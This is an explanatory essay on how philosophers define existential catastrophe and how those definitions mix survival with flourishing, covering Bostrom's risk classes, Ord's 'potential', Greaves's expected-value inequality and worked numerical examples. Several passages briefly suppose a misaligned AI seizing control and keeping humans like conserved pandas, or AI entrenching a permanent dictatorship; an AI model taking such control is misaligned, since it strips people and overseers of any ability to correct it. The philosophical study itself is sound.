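# How definitions of existential risk blur the line between survival and flourishing

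## What the debate over survival and flourishing is about

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes extinction or a comparably large and lasting loss of future value. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. Philosophers use these terms when they discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people who study these threats think preventing them is the best thing anyone can do for the distant future. More recently, some have asked whether it matters as much to improve the futures in which humanity does survive. The two goals are called survival and flourishing. The choice between them is hard to state clearly because the usual definitions of existential catastrophe already include some futures in which many people survive.

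*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) describes an authoritarian state that builds superintelligent AI before anyone else and uses its lead to dominate the world. An AI police force stops rebellions, an AI army makes a coup impossible, and the leader passes control to an AI successor with the same goals before dying. Suppose this regime lasts for millions of years, with billions of people living under it at any one time, poor and closely watched. Humanity has not gone extinct. Is work to prevent the regime survival work or flourishing work?

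Everyday language doesn't help much. The people are alive, so they seem to lack a good life, not survival. But we also say that a republic did not survive a coup in which hardly anyone died, and in that sense something has failed to survive here. Specialists have also classified the case both ways. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) lists reducing the concentration of power in human hands among the ways to improve futures in which humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper published five months later, gives a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes as an example of existential catastrophe. It also points out that a permanent dictatorship could be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wants. So to classify a permanent dictatorship,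 one also has to know how much value its world contains, which requires a scale for measuring value.

### Longtermism and expected value

Longtermism is, roughly, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks people face today. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines it in much this way, with effects thousands or even millions of years from now in mind. Strong longtermism holds that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. Neither view includes the claim that preventing extinction is the best way to have that impact, a distinction that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, draws explicitly.

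Because the future is uncertain, longtermists usually compare actions by expected value, which they find by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding the results. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the *Better Futures* essays measures a future by how much better or worse intelligent life from Earth makes the universe. It sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. "Best feasible" means the future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, not a logically perfect one. A future with more suffering than good would fall below 0.

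If a world has a 10% chance of extinction, which is worth 0, and a 90% chance of surviving to a future worth 0.5, its expected value is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Cutting the chance of extinction to 5% would raise the expected value to 0.475, and so would keeping that chance at 10% and raising the value of the future if the world survives to about 0.53.

Extinction on this scale means the premature end of Earth-originating intelligent life, which could outlast *Homo sapiens*. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that if other intelligent and sentient beings replaced us, whether our descendants or something we had built, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. The definition includes "premature" because the universe will not support life forever, and considering an end that physics makes unavoidable doesn't help anyone decide what to do.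 The scale measures a future as a share of what is achievable, so a pleasant future can still score low. MacAskill thinks that a common-sense utopia, a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what we now want, might be only slightly better than the present when compared with the best feasible future.

The main reason to think most of the value lies far ahead is that so many people could live then. A typical mammalian species would have more than 200,000 years left at our age, and the Earth may stay habitable for humans for another billion years. In the smallest scenario Greaves and MacAskill consider, civilisation stays on Earth for a million years with 10 billion lives per century, which comes to 10^14 future lives. If it spread across the Milky Way, the figure would be 10^36, without counting digital minds. Large scenarios dominate the expected number of future people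 even when they are unlikely. A 50% credence that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% credence in a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the smallest estimate by about 100. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10^24.

Concluding that most value lies in the future because many people will live then also requires a moral premise. The premise, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, is that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. The argument fails if you discount future welfare merely for being in the future, even at a modest rate. It also requires the effects of present actions to last. Greaves and MacAskill look for "persistent states", conditions the world would stay in for an extremely long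 time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, and the AI-backed dictatorship is another.

Some practical conclusions depend more than others on the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives in the near term. The same sum spent on preventing extinction-level pandemics adds 200 million expected future lives if the future holds 10^24 people, but only 0.02 if it holds 10^14, slightly less than the nets save. Even on the smaller estimate, spending on the risks of superintelligent AI does better than the nets, at the equivalent of 100 lives per $100, though Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures.

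### Whether extinction is bad at all

Putting extinction at 0 fixes a point on the scale, but it doesn't show that extinction would be much worse than the alternative. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be. Their dispute is part of population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

Totalists hold that the goodness of an outcome, as far as welfare goes, is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. If future lives would be good on average, extinction removes almost all of that sum, which makes it far worse than the deaths alone. On a person-affecting approach, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is worse for the billions killed in the catastrophe, but not for the people who would have lived later, because they never exist. Greaves and MacAskill write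 that, on this approach, premature extinction is in itself at worst neutral.

Many people also hold the view, known as the Asymmetry, that creating miserable lives makes the world worse but creating happy lives doesn't make it better. In *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Southan explains that any continuing population will include some unhappy people, so under the Asymmetry its survival appears to add something bad and nothing good. Mogensen argues that the Asymmetry does not support this conclusion.

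Others are pessimistic on different grounds. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) cites David Benatar, who claims that it would be better if there were no more conscious life, and Todd May, who takes seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable because of what humans do to other animals. Derek Parfit leaned towards optimism, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Some philosophers think extinction would be terrible because humanity is something valuable that already exists and that we ought to conserve, a reason that has little to do with adding up happy lives. In Qureshi and Wiblin's account of a December 2025 interview, Mogensen takes the case for extinction seriously but still concludes that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

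Most work on existential risk sets all this aside. Greaves assumes "for simplicity" that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as extinction or worse. If the assumption is false, this definition no longer picks out very bad events and needs a different benchmark. Greaves adds that people who reject the assumption would probably still want a concept of existential catastrophe and would still count a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as one.

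The dictatorship differs from extinction in that a large population exists whether or not it is prevented, and the only question is how well those people live. Greaves and MacAskill argue that improving the lives of a large population of roughly fixed size is good on almost any plausible view in population ethics, even if the continuation of civilisation would be bad on balance. Someone unmoved by extinction can therefore have strong reasons to prevent the dictatorship. The following sections keep Greaves's assumption, as the literature does.

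### Two priorities and an awkward overlap

Among longtermists who think extinction would be very bad, one camp gives priority to preventing existential catastrophe. Its slogan comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that for risk-neutral total utilitarians, who care only about the expected sum of welfare, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". If 10^14 people are still to come, even lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives in expectation. Extinction also can't be undone, so later events are unlikely to erode the benefit of preventing it.

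In his August 2025 essays, MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is "in the same ballpark of priority" as ensuring survival. He starts with how much room there is for improvement. In the two-outcome world above, eliminating the risk of extinction would add 0.05 to expected value, while raising the value of the surviving future from 0.5 to 1 would add 0.45, nine times as much. Nobody can do either completely, though, and a bigger problem may be harder to make progress on. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view and says it keeps him from ranking flourishing first. In favor of his view, he argues that flourishing is more neglected, because most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but very few worry about whether society will have made some subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now.

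This disagreement over where to spend effort is complicated by the first camp's central term, "existential risk", which doesn't mean the same thing as a risk to survival. Bostrom's definition covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction, and Toby Ord's refers only to lost potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* states that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. Extinction isn't sufficient because worthy successors might carry on. Nor is it necessary, since humans could survive such a catastrophe. Besides the dictatorship, a misaligned AI might take control and create a future of almost no value, while conserving a population of humans much as we conserve giant pandas. Greaves adds a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, and a change in climate that permanently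 and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

People survive in every one of these futures, and in most of them their lives could have gone far better. An altruist who works only on existential risk by trying to prevent a permanent dictatorship is trying to improve the lives of people who would exist anyway. That is work on flourishing in the ordinary sense of the word. MacAskill's terms don't follow ordinary usage either. He uses "Surviving" to mean avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, so a world with billions of living humans can count as one that did not survive.

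The definitions matter because people use them to set priorities. If the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, its probability is part of existential risk. Reclassifying it as a poor way of surviving lowers existential risk and makes the average surviving future worse. The expected value of the future stays the same, but the survival problem now looks smaller and the flourishing problem larger. MacAskill's comparison of the two problems can shift in this way because it uses a model that multiplies the chance of surviving by the value of the future given survival.

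### Three questions for any definition

Whether the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe depends on which events count, how much value an event must destroy, and what the loss is measured against. Authors often answer all three questions in a single phrase. Two people can agree about the facts of a case and about one of the answers but disagree about the others.

Definitions of existential risk differ partly in the kinds of events they include. A definition might include only extinction, or it might also include events that leave survivors. The broader kind needs criteria for whether the damage must be permanent and how certain that must be. A regime that falls after a thousand years, for example, has done terrible harm, but may make very little difference on a scale of millions of years.

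Phrases such as "drastic" or "a large fraction" leave open how large a loss must be to count as existential. Greaves thinks this is appropriate because the concept itself is vague, and considers 50% and 90% both reasonable cut-offs.

Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on the baseline used to measure the loss. Suppose the dictatorship, with a value of 0.09, is also possible in the world with an expected value of 0.45, but too improbable to shift that figure much. It would lose 91% of the value of the best feasible future, but 80% of the value expected beforehand, since 0.09 is a fifth of 0.45. With a cut-off of 50%, it is an existential catastrophe on either baseline, but with a cut-off of 90%, it is one only when measured against the best feasible future.

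## Existential catastrophe as extinction or lost potential

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves revises this to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The revised definition covers life that began on Earth, wherever it now lives. If Earth became uninhabitable while people lived equally good lives on other planets, that would not be an existential catastrophe. And if all life that began on Earth died out, that would be no less of an existential catastrophe because an unrelated alien civilisation existed.

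This definition is fairly clear, because people who disagree about what makes a future good can still agree about whether anyone is left in it. The word "sentient" does create some odd cases. If intelligent machines that feel nothing replaced us, that would be extinction on Greaves's definition, but arguably not if we left out "sentient", because something intelligent that came from Earth would still exist. Greaves adds that unfeeling machines might create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind, in which case their takeover need not be a catastrophe. If those beings were not intelligent, though, the takeover would still be extinction by her definition.

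The bigger problem is that the extinction definition excludes the permanent dictatorship and a permanent fall to subsistence, though either would massively reduce total welfare, much as extinction would. Greaves rejects the definition for this reason. She has some sympathy for people who object that "existential" is then the wrong word, because these cases aren't obviously about the existence of anything. But she suggests one could reply that they do concern the existence of something, perhaps a flourishing future for humanity. On that reply, preventing the dictatorship is survival work because the flourishing future has to survive.

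### The four classes of existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as a threat either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He derived this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A risk to the whole of humanity is existential if it is "terminal", a term that covers more than death. A life sentence is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people, because the victims live on with little chance of the lives they want. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

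In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition to cover any risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely or suffer "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divided such risks into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. "Humanity" in these classes means Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*. All four depend on the idea of technological maturity, which humanity reaches when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. A civilisation can be mature without having built everything, as long as it could do so easily and quickly.

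In this classification, human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth in the billion or so years that remain, but Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, especially if the great apes died out too. Even if one did, it might lack the qualities we have reason to value.

Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. One form is unrecovered collapse, in which civilisation falls apart, perhaps after a nuclear war, and nobody rebuilds it. Bostrom says this scenario needs an explanation of why nobody does. The collapse might have destroyed a critical resource, for example, or someone might have discovered a way for tiny groups to bring civilisation down. Progress could also plateau, perhaps because a stable world regime uses surveillance and neurochemical manipulation to block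 change. Or civilisation could collapse and recover repeatedly. This recurrent collapse is less likely the more cycles one imagines, because humanity should eventually either break out of the pattern or fail to recover.

In a flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". By "dismally", Bostrom means that humanity realises only a small part of the value it could have, and by "irremediably", that nobody can feasibly put this right later. Humanity may never put its technology to good use, which he calls unconsummated realization. His example is a future in which machines replace biological intelligence but aren't conscious, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. Such a takeover is extinction under Greaves's definition. In an ephemeral realization, humanity uses its technology well at first, but the good state can't last. Humanity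 might split into factions that can never reunite, and then waste its resources on war, economic competition or a race to colonise space.

Bostrom includes subsequent ruination mainly for completeness. In this scenario, a mature civilisation has good prospects but later loses them. He thinks the only thing we can do about it now is try to reach maturity in good condition. A civilisation with many self-sustaining colonies would be hard to ruin, and the main danger may be hostile outsiders such as extraterrestrials. Bostrom calls it an existential success if humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential and dies out only because the universe can no longer support it.

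Flawed realization is a failure to flourish that need not involve death or even unhappiness. One of Bostrom's examples is a future with "vast numbers of very happy minds" but without some other ingredient that a maximally valuable future needs. This example is hard to square with his general description of existential risks as "crushing", meaning that they cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in the quality of life. Very happy minds have suffered no such reduction compared with people who have actually lived. Their world falls short only in comparison with the better one that humanity could have built.

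Bostrom also imagines a fully reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Everyone might agree on a wish and get exactly what they asked for, but the result could still be an existential catastrophe if they failed to notice that the future they chose was dismally flawed. MacAskill gives a very similar worry, about subtle moral mistakes, as a reason to work on flourishing. Anyone who follows Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, therefore already has a reason to find out what a good future would be. Bostrom even counts as existential risks some situations in which we know exactly what will happen and are unsure only whether it would be terrible.

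The AI-backed dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill describe could belong to more than one of Bostrom's four classes. If its rulers hold technology back for good, humanity never reaches maturity and the case is a plateau, which is a form of stagnation. If they have a superintelligent AI that could quickly develop everything else, humanity is already mature by Bostrom's standard, even though billions of people are poor, and the case is a flawed realization. Bostrom regards extinction and stagnation as purely descriptive classes, but says that flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a judgement about value. So whether one has to evaluate the dictatorship before calling it an existential catastrophe depends on whether its rulers have such an AI.

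In 2002, Bostrom already counted failure to flourish as an existential risk. He sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but humanity never becomes posthuman, meaning roughly that technology never takes it far beyond present human capacities. In a shriek, humanity becomes posthuman, but only in an extremely narrow band of what is "possible and desirable". In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps them only to a minuscule degree.

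Shrieks are close to what Bostrom later called flawed realizations. One example of a shriek is an intolerant and stable world government that decides to realise only a very small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. Another is a single human mind, uploaded to a computer, that becomes far more intelligent than everyone else and shapes the world to suit itself. Bostrom noted that we can't tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable. He added the word "desirable" to his main definition only in 2013, but the category of shrieks had depended on the idea from the start.

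The meaning of "desirable" can change what counts as an existential risk. Many people alive today want to live long enough to become posthuman. Bostrom wrote that if a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman future eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, unless life extension or freezing the dead for later revival became widespread. He left open whether "desirable" should have this meaning.

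Bostrom changed his treatment of extinction between the two papers. In 2002 he wrote that if it were better not to exist, we should not count collective suicide as an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including those that would be relatively benign on some theories of value, and wrote that it is "not part of the definition" that an existential catastrophe is bad all things considered. One catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. This makes the concept somewhat lopsided. Calling a mature civilisation a flawed realization requires judging that it has lost most of its possible value, but premature extinction counts as an existential catastrophe even for someone who thinks it would be good.

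### Desired dystopias and partial loss

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't need to mention extinction separately, because extinction destroys potential too. Greaves considers Ord's definition and Bostrom's essentially equivalent.

Ord classifies existential catastrophes by their permanent outcome: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he illustrated unrecoverable collapse with a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people can never rebuild civilisation and must live as foragers. His example of dystopia was "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has enslaved people across the globe.

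The EA Forum's *Dystopia* entry explains that Ord also classifies dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and most people want a desired one. His examples of the last kind include worlds that never recognise some serious injustice, worlds permanently committed to a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds in which we deliberately replace ourselves with machines that we wrongly believe can feel. The inhabitants of a desired dystopia could report that their lives were going well.

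Ord accepts that even making the present permanent could be an existential catastrophe. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, then permanently giving up further technological progress would destroy most of that potential. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the long-term result may be catastrophic. The same reasoning seems to apply to MacAskill's common-sense utopia. MacAskill suggests that it might be only slightly better than the present when compared with the best feasible future. If he is right, getting stuck there would also be an existential catastrophe, despite its abundance.

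Ord leaves the threshold for existential catastrophe vague. He includes cases in which some very minor flourishing is still possible, or in which there is a remote chance of recovery, but adds that a catastrophe is existential only if it destroys "the greater part of our potential" and leaves very little. These two conditions differ, since a catastrophe that destroyed 60% of our potential would destroy the greater part of it but still leave quite a lot.

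*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, takes the stricter view and suggests changing the definition to the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's long-term potential. Losing less than that would be a "non-existential trajectory change", which might still be very important. Under this proposal, preventing a moral mistake that would permanently reduce what humanity could achieve by 95% counts as existential risk reduction, but preventing one that would permanently reduce it by a third does not. The work might consist of exactly the same moral inquiry in both cases.

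Like Bostrom, Ord doesn't use "humanity" to mean only our species. If we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, beings that can respond to moral reasons, he counts them as part of humanity. He also counts what humanity could do for animals and others as part of its potential. Convergence Analysis points out that destroying this potential might not be overwhelmingly bad, or bad at all, if unrelated moral agents elsewhere would make good use of our part of the universe. That would be another case that meets the definition of existential catastrophe without being bad, though the possibility is highly speculative.

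### What potential could mean

Ord deliberately doesn't specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves tests two definitions that Ord considers in a note. Under one, potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. It can then fall but never rise, since a future that has become impossible presumably stays impossible. For example, if you decide not to go to a party, you might permanently lose the chance to share your life with someone you would have met there.

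One difficulty is that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly, so the best possible future would still be possible and extinction would destroy no potential. Greaves's other objection uses a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and is highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it.

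Suppose the takeover reduces humanity's chance of a free future from 90% to 1%. If the revolt succeeds early enough, humanity could still achieve everything it could have achieved before. So if humanity's potential is the best future still open to it, the takeover has destroyed no potential and is not an existential catastrophe. This is hard to believe, and it conflicts with what Ord says about recovery, since he explicitly counts cases with a remote chance of recovery as existential catastrophes.

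If only realistic possibilities count towards humanity's potential, the definition needs a cut-off for how probable a possibility must be. With a cut-off of 2%, a regime with a 1% chance of falling destroys humanity's potential, while an otherwise identical regime with a 3% chance leaves it intact. Greaves thinks it is more natural to weight every possibility by its probability, which leads to a definition in terms of expected value.

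Potential could also mean how well we would expect things to go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. This definition has some appeal because it distinguishes what humanity can do from what it will do. Preventing existential catastrophe would preserve humanity's options, and flourishing would mean using them well. Convergence Analysis makes much the same distinction between losing potential and keeping it but never using it well. Bostrom's wording is less consistent. He defines existential risk by the destruction of potential, but elsewhere in the same paper describes it as the permanent failure "to realize its potential". A free and capable civilisation that never used its opportunities well would fit the second description, but not obviously the definition.

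Greaves objects that many of the scenarios we worry about are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to act well in them. The permanent dictatorship is one example. If the rulers belong to humanity, the best possible course of action includes their giving up power, so humanity would still have its potential under their rule. If the last human ruler died and left an AI in charge, people could no longer end the regime by acting well, and the potential would be gone, at least if the AI isn't part of humanity. The people living under the regime might not notice any difference. A definition that separates preserving options from using them therefore fails to count some of the worst political futures as existential catastrophes. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

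### Technological maturity as a contested ideal

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that definitions like these depend on an ideal of the future that most people probably don't share. They call it the techno-utopian approach. It combines total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that it is valuable to explore enhanced and posthuman forms of life. One of their examples is permanent stagnation, in which people live on Earth sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's classification counts this as an existential catastrophe, along with a nuclear war that soon kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this grouping unintuitive.

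Bostrom estimates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10^18 years of life between them. His lower estimate for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10^34 years, and digital minds would add far more. If value is proportional to the amount of good life, the sustainable Earth would achieve only one part in 10^16 of what was possible, making it practically indistinguishable in value from extinction.

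People who don't add up value in this way have much less reason to call the sustainable Earth a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges using a simplified version of one class of moral theories, and he argues that other theories also support preventing existential catastrophe. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to humanity's shared project of building a more just and peaceful society, seeking knowledge and developing its cultural traditions. Extinction would end that project, but humanity might continue much of it during a billion years of equality without much new technology. Views like Adams's therefore seem to support Bostrom more strongly on extinction than on stagnation.

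The evidence on how many people share the techno-utopian ideal is thin. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, a much broader view than total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male. This suggests that transhumanists come from a narrow group, but it doesn't show how many others might agree with them. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the wider population would agree. They accept that an unpopular view could be right, but they worry that a field concerned with everyone's future relies so heavily on one unrepresentative view despite deep moral uncertainty.

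Ord's definition doesn't mention technology, but Cremer and Kemp think that in practice it differs little from one that does. His account of our potential focuses heavily on expansion into space, and he regards a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, which someone who cares most about freedom or virtue might not. Cremer and Kemp also find his plan for the future circular. He wants humanity to make itself safe first, and only then to hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is, but it is hard to see how we could tell that our potential is safe before we know what it is. They grant that some threats are easy to identify anyway. An asteroid strike, for example, would remove many plausibly good options. Dystopias are harder to identify, because we have to know something about what is valuable to recognise one.

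One possible response to the problem is a purely descriptive definition, with no evaluative terms. Greaves discusses such definitions, which Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to her could have advantages, for instance in scientific settings that discourage value judgements. She knows of none in the literature except definitions in terms of premature extinction, which she thinks are too narrow. One can make a definition more descriptive by replacing its evaluative terms with a description of the events one believes to be the important ones. But that choice of events depends on one's own values and empirical beliefs, and people with different beliefs may think the definition describes the wrong events.

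Bostrom defines permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, as never reaching a certain level of technology, yet Cremer and Kemp use it to show that his definition of existential risk contains a contested ideal. An openly evaluative definition, such as the loss of most of the future's value, requires less commitment to technology. It leaves open whether the billion-year Earth is a catastrophe, and a transhumanist and an egalitarian can apply it with different results. Cremer and Kemp consider this openness dangerous because researchers may fill in their own values without noticing. They credit Bostrom with making his commitments explicit, which makes them easier to reject.

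With a descriptive definition, people can agree that an event is an existential catastrophe but disagree about how bad it is, whereas with an evaluative one, they agree that existential catastrophes are very bad but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves doesn't think either kind is clearly better for discussion. For scientific purposes, she would keep the concept evaluative and use it to choose which events to study, such as an AI-enabled lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Scientists could then analyse those events in less evaluative terms.

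Cremer and Kemp similarly propose separating research on the causes and probability of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethics of extinction, and from what they call existential ethics, the study of which forms of society are good. Scientists could then estimate the probability of extinction without first deciding what an ideal future looks like. The AI-backed dictatorship would fall under existential ethics. Cremer and Kemp suggest that this field start with dystopias that most theories of value reject. Bostrom expects general agreement about at least one of them, in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem with powerful technology that nobody uses.

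## Existential catastrophe as lost expected value, and its positive counterpart

If humanity's potential amounts to expected value, as Greaves concludes, we can define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value without mentioning potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already done this in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), five years before Ord returned to potential in *The Precipice*. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. "Value" means whatever we care about and want in the world, so people with different values can all use the definition, though they may disagree about which events meet it.

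Cotton-Barratt and Ord arrive at this definition by considering two totalitarian regimes. The first uses mass surveillance to remove any chance of escape, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime did most of the damage long before. Bostrom's definition correctly identifies the takeover as the catastrophe. The second regime leaves a slight chance of escape, like Greaves's dictatorship with an escape hatch, and it's unclear whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. We have the same reasons to avoid this takeover, but if humanity does escape, it's odd to say that the takeover permanently destroyed anything.

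Expected value avoids the problem because it can fall most of the way without reaching zero. Suppose a free future is worth 1, life under the regime is worth 0, and the takeover cuts the chance of a free future from 90% to 1%. Expected value falls from 0.9 to 0.01, a loss of almost 99%. If the last hope of escape later disappears, expected value falls from 0.01 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe because it eliminates all the remaining expected value, even though the loss is only about a ninetieth as large as the loss from the takeover.

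But two catastrophes can occur in a row only if life under the regime is nearly worthless. If it is worth 0.09, like the dictatorship in the earlier example, losing the 1% chance of escape lowers expected value only from about 0.099 to 0.09, a loss of about 9%, which few people would call a large fraction.

### Greaves's inequality

Greaves also considers a definition without the word "expected", on which an existential catastrophe is any event that in fact destroys most of the future's value. People living through a takeover then couldn't be sure it was an existential catastrophe, because it might not last. The definition would also cover some innocent acts. Suppose you help someone cross the road, this slightly changes which people are later born, and through a chain of such effects a permanent dictatorship arises a century later. Your help would then count as an existential catastrophe.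 Greaves finds this a little strange but perhaps acceptable. The definition doesn't imply that anyone should try to stop people helping each other, since for all we can tell beforehand, not helping is just as likely to lead to dictatorship.

One might reply that a catastrophe has to contain its own harm, as a tsunami contains the deaths it causes. Greaves rejects this requirement because it would rule out the standard examples. Most of what humanity loses through extinction or a permanent dictatorship lies in the centuries afterwards. She prefers to ask how far an event lowers the value one could expect. For a given person at a given time, an event C is an existential catastrophe if and only if

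E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is the value of the way the world turns out, p is the set of probabilities that fit the person's evidence at that time, and E[V, p] is the resulting expected value. The probabilities become p_C if we suppose that C happens, and p_X if we suppose immediate, painless human extinction. The left side is therefore the expected value that C removes. The bracket on the right is the expected value that such an extinction would remove, which Greaves treats as the value of humanity's future. The fraction α is the cut-off, for which she suggests 90% but also accepts 50%.

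The earlier dictatorship lowers expected value from 0.45 to 0.09, a loss of 0.36. That is enough to count as an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, which requires a loss of 0.225, but not if α is 90%, which requires a loss of 0.405.

Both sides of the inequality are differences, so theleave of the zero point on the value scale doesn't affect the result. The value of things that would exist with or without humanity, such as the pleasures of distant aliens, cancels out. But the formula needs Greaves's assumption that extinction would be bad. Suppose the future had an expected value of −0.2 and extinction had a value of 0. With α at 50%, the right side would be −0.1. An event that changed nothing would make the left side 0, which is greater than −0.1, so it would count as an existential catastrophe.

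The formula also requires a finite expected value. The blog post *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)* points out that expected value might be infinite or undefined if value has no upper limit and extremely valuable futures aren't improbable enough. Losing "a large fraction" of it would then be meaningless. The post suggests comparing prospects by stochastic dominance instead. Roughly, one prospect is worse than another if it never gives a better chance of reaching any particular level of value and gives a worse chance of reaching at least one. This test can show that an event has made our prospects worse even when their expected value isn't finite, but not whether they are 50% or 90% worse, so α would have nothing to apply to.

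### Bad news and bad events

To use the inequality, we need to know how to suppose that C happens. We can't wait and see how people's beliefs change, because extinction leaves nobody to become more pessimistic, and a dictatorship might be permanent without its subjects ever finding out.

An obvious alternative is conditioning, or adjusting the probabilities as one would on learning that C had happened. Greaves tests this with the case "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Suppose everyone else then finds compelling evidence that the regime is permanent.

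Suppose people had given the regime a 10% chance of being permanent, and the future is worth 0 if it is permanent and 0.5 if it isn't. The future's expected value is then 0.45. Once people condition on the discovery, they are almost certain that the regime is permanent, and the expected value drops to nearly 0. The inequality then classes the discovery as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it would be better to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over and that the discovery was only evidence of it.

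She therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, which asks what would happen if people made the discovery and everything before it stayed the same, rather than what we would believe if we learned of it. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the probability of permanence stays at 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the evidence is misleading. Expected value stays at 0.45, so the discovery isn't a catastrophe. If the discovery made the resistance give up, imaging would include that effect. Decision theorists use the same method to distinguish actions that cause good results from actions that are merely signs of them.

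Readers had raised this problem in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. One asked about a comet on course for Earth. If expected value depends on what we know, discovering the comet is itself a catastrophe. Another remarked that we could keep expected value high by never looking into existential risks. Greaves is less worried about such bad advice. She thinks we probably can't make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely, so counting a discovery as a catastrophe wouldn't lead anyone to misdirect money.

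Another reader objected that the word "value" was too slippery, because for Christians an irrefutable proof that their religion was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. With imaging, it wouldn't, or at least not for the reason the reader had in mind, because the proof would reveal that nobody was ever going to have eternal life rather than cause anyone to lose it.

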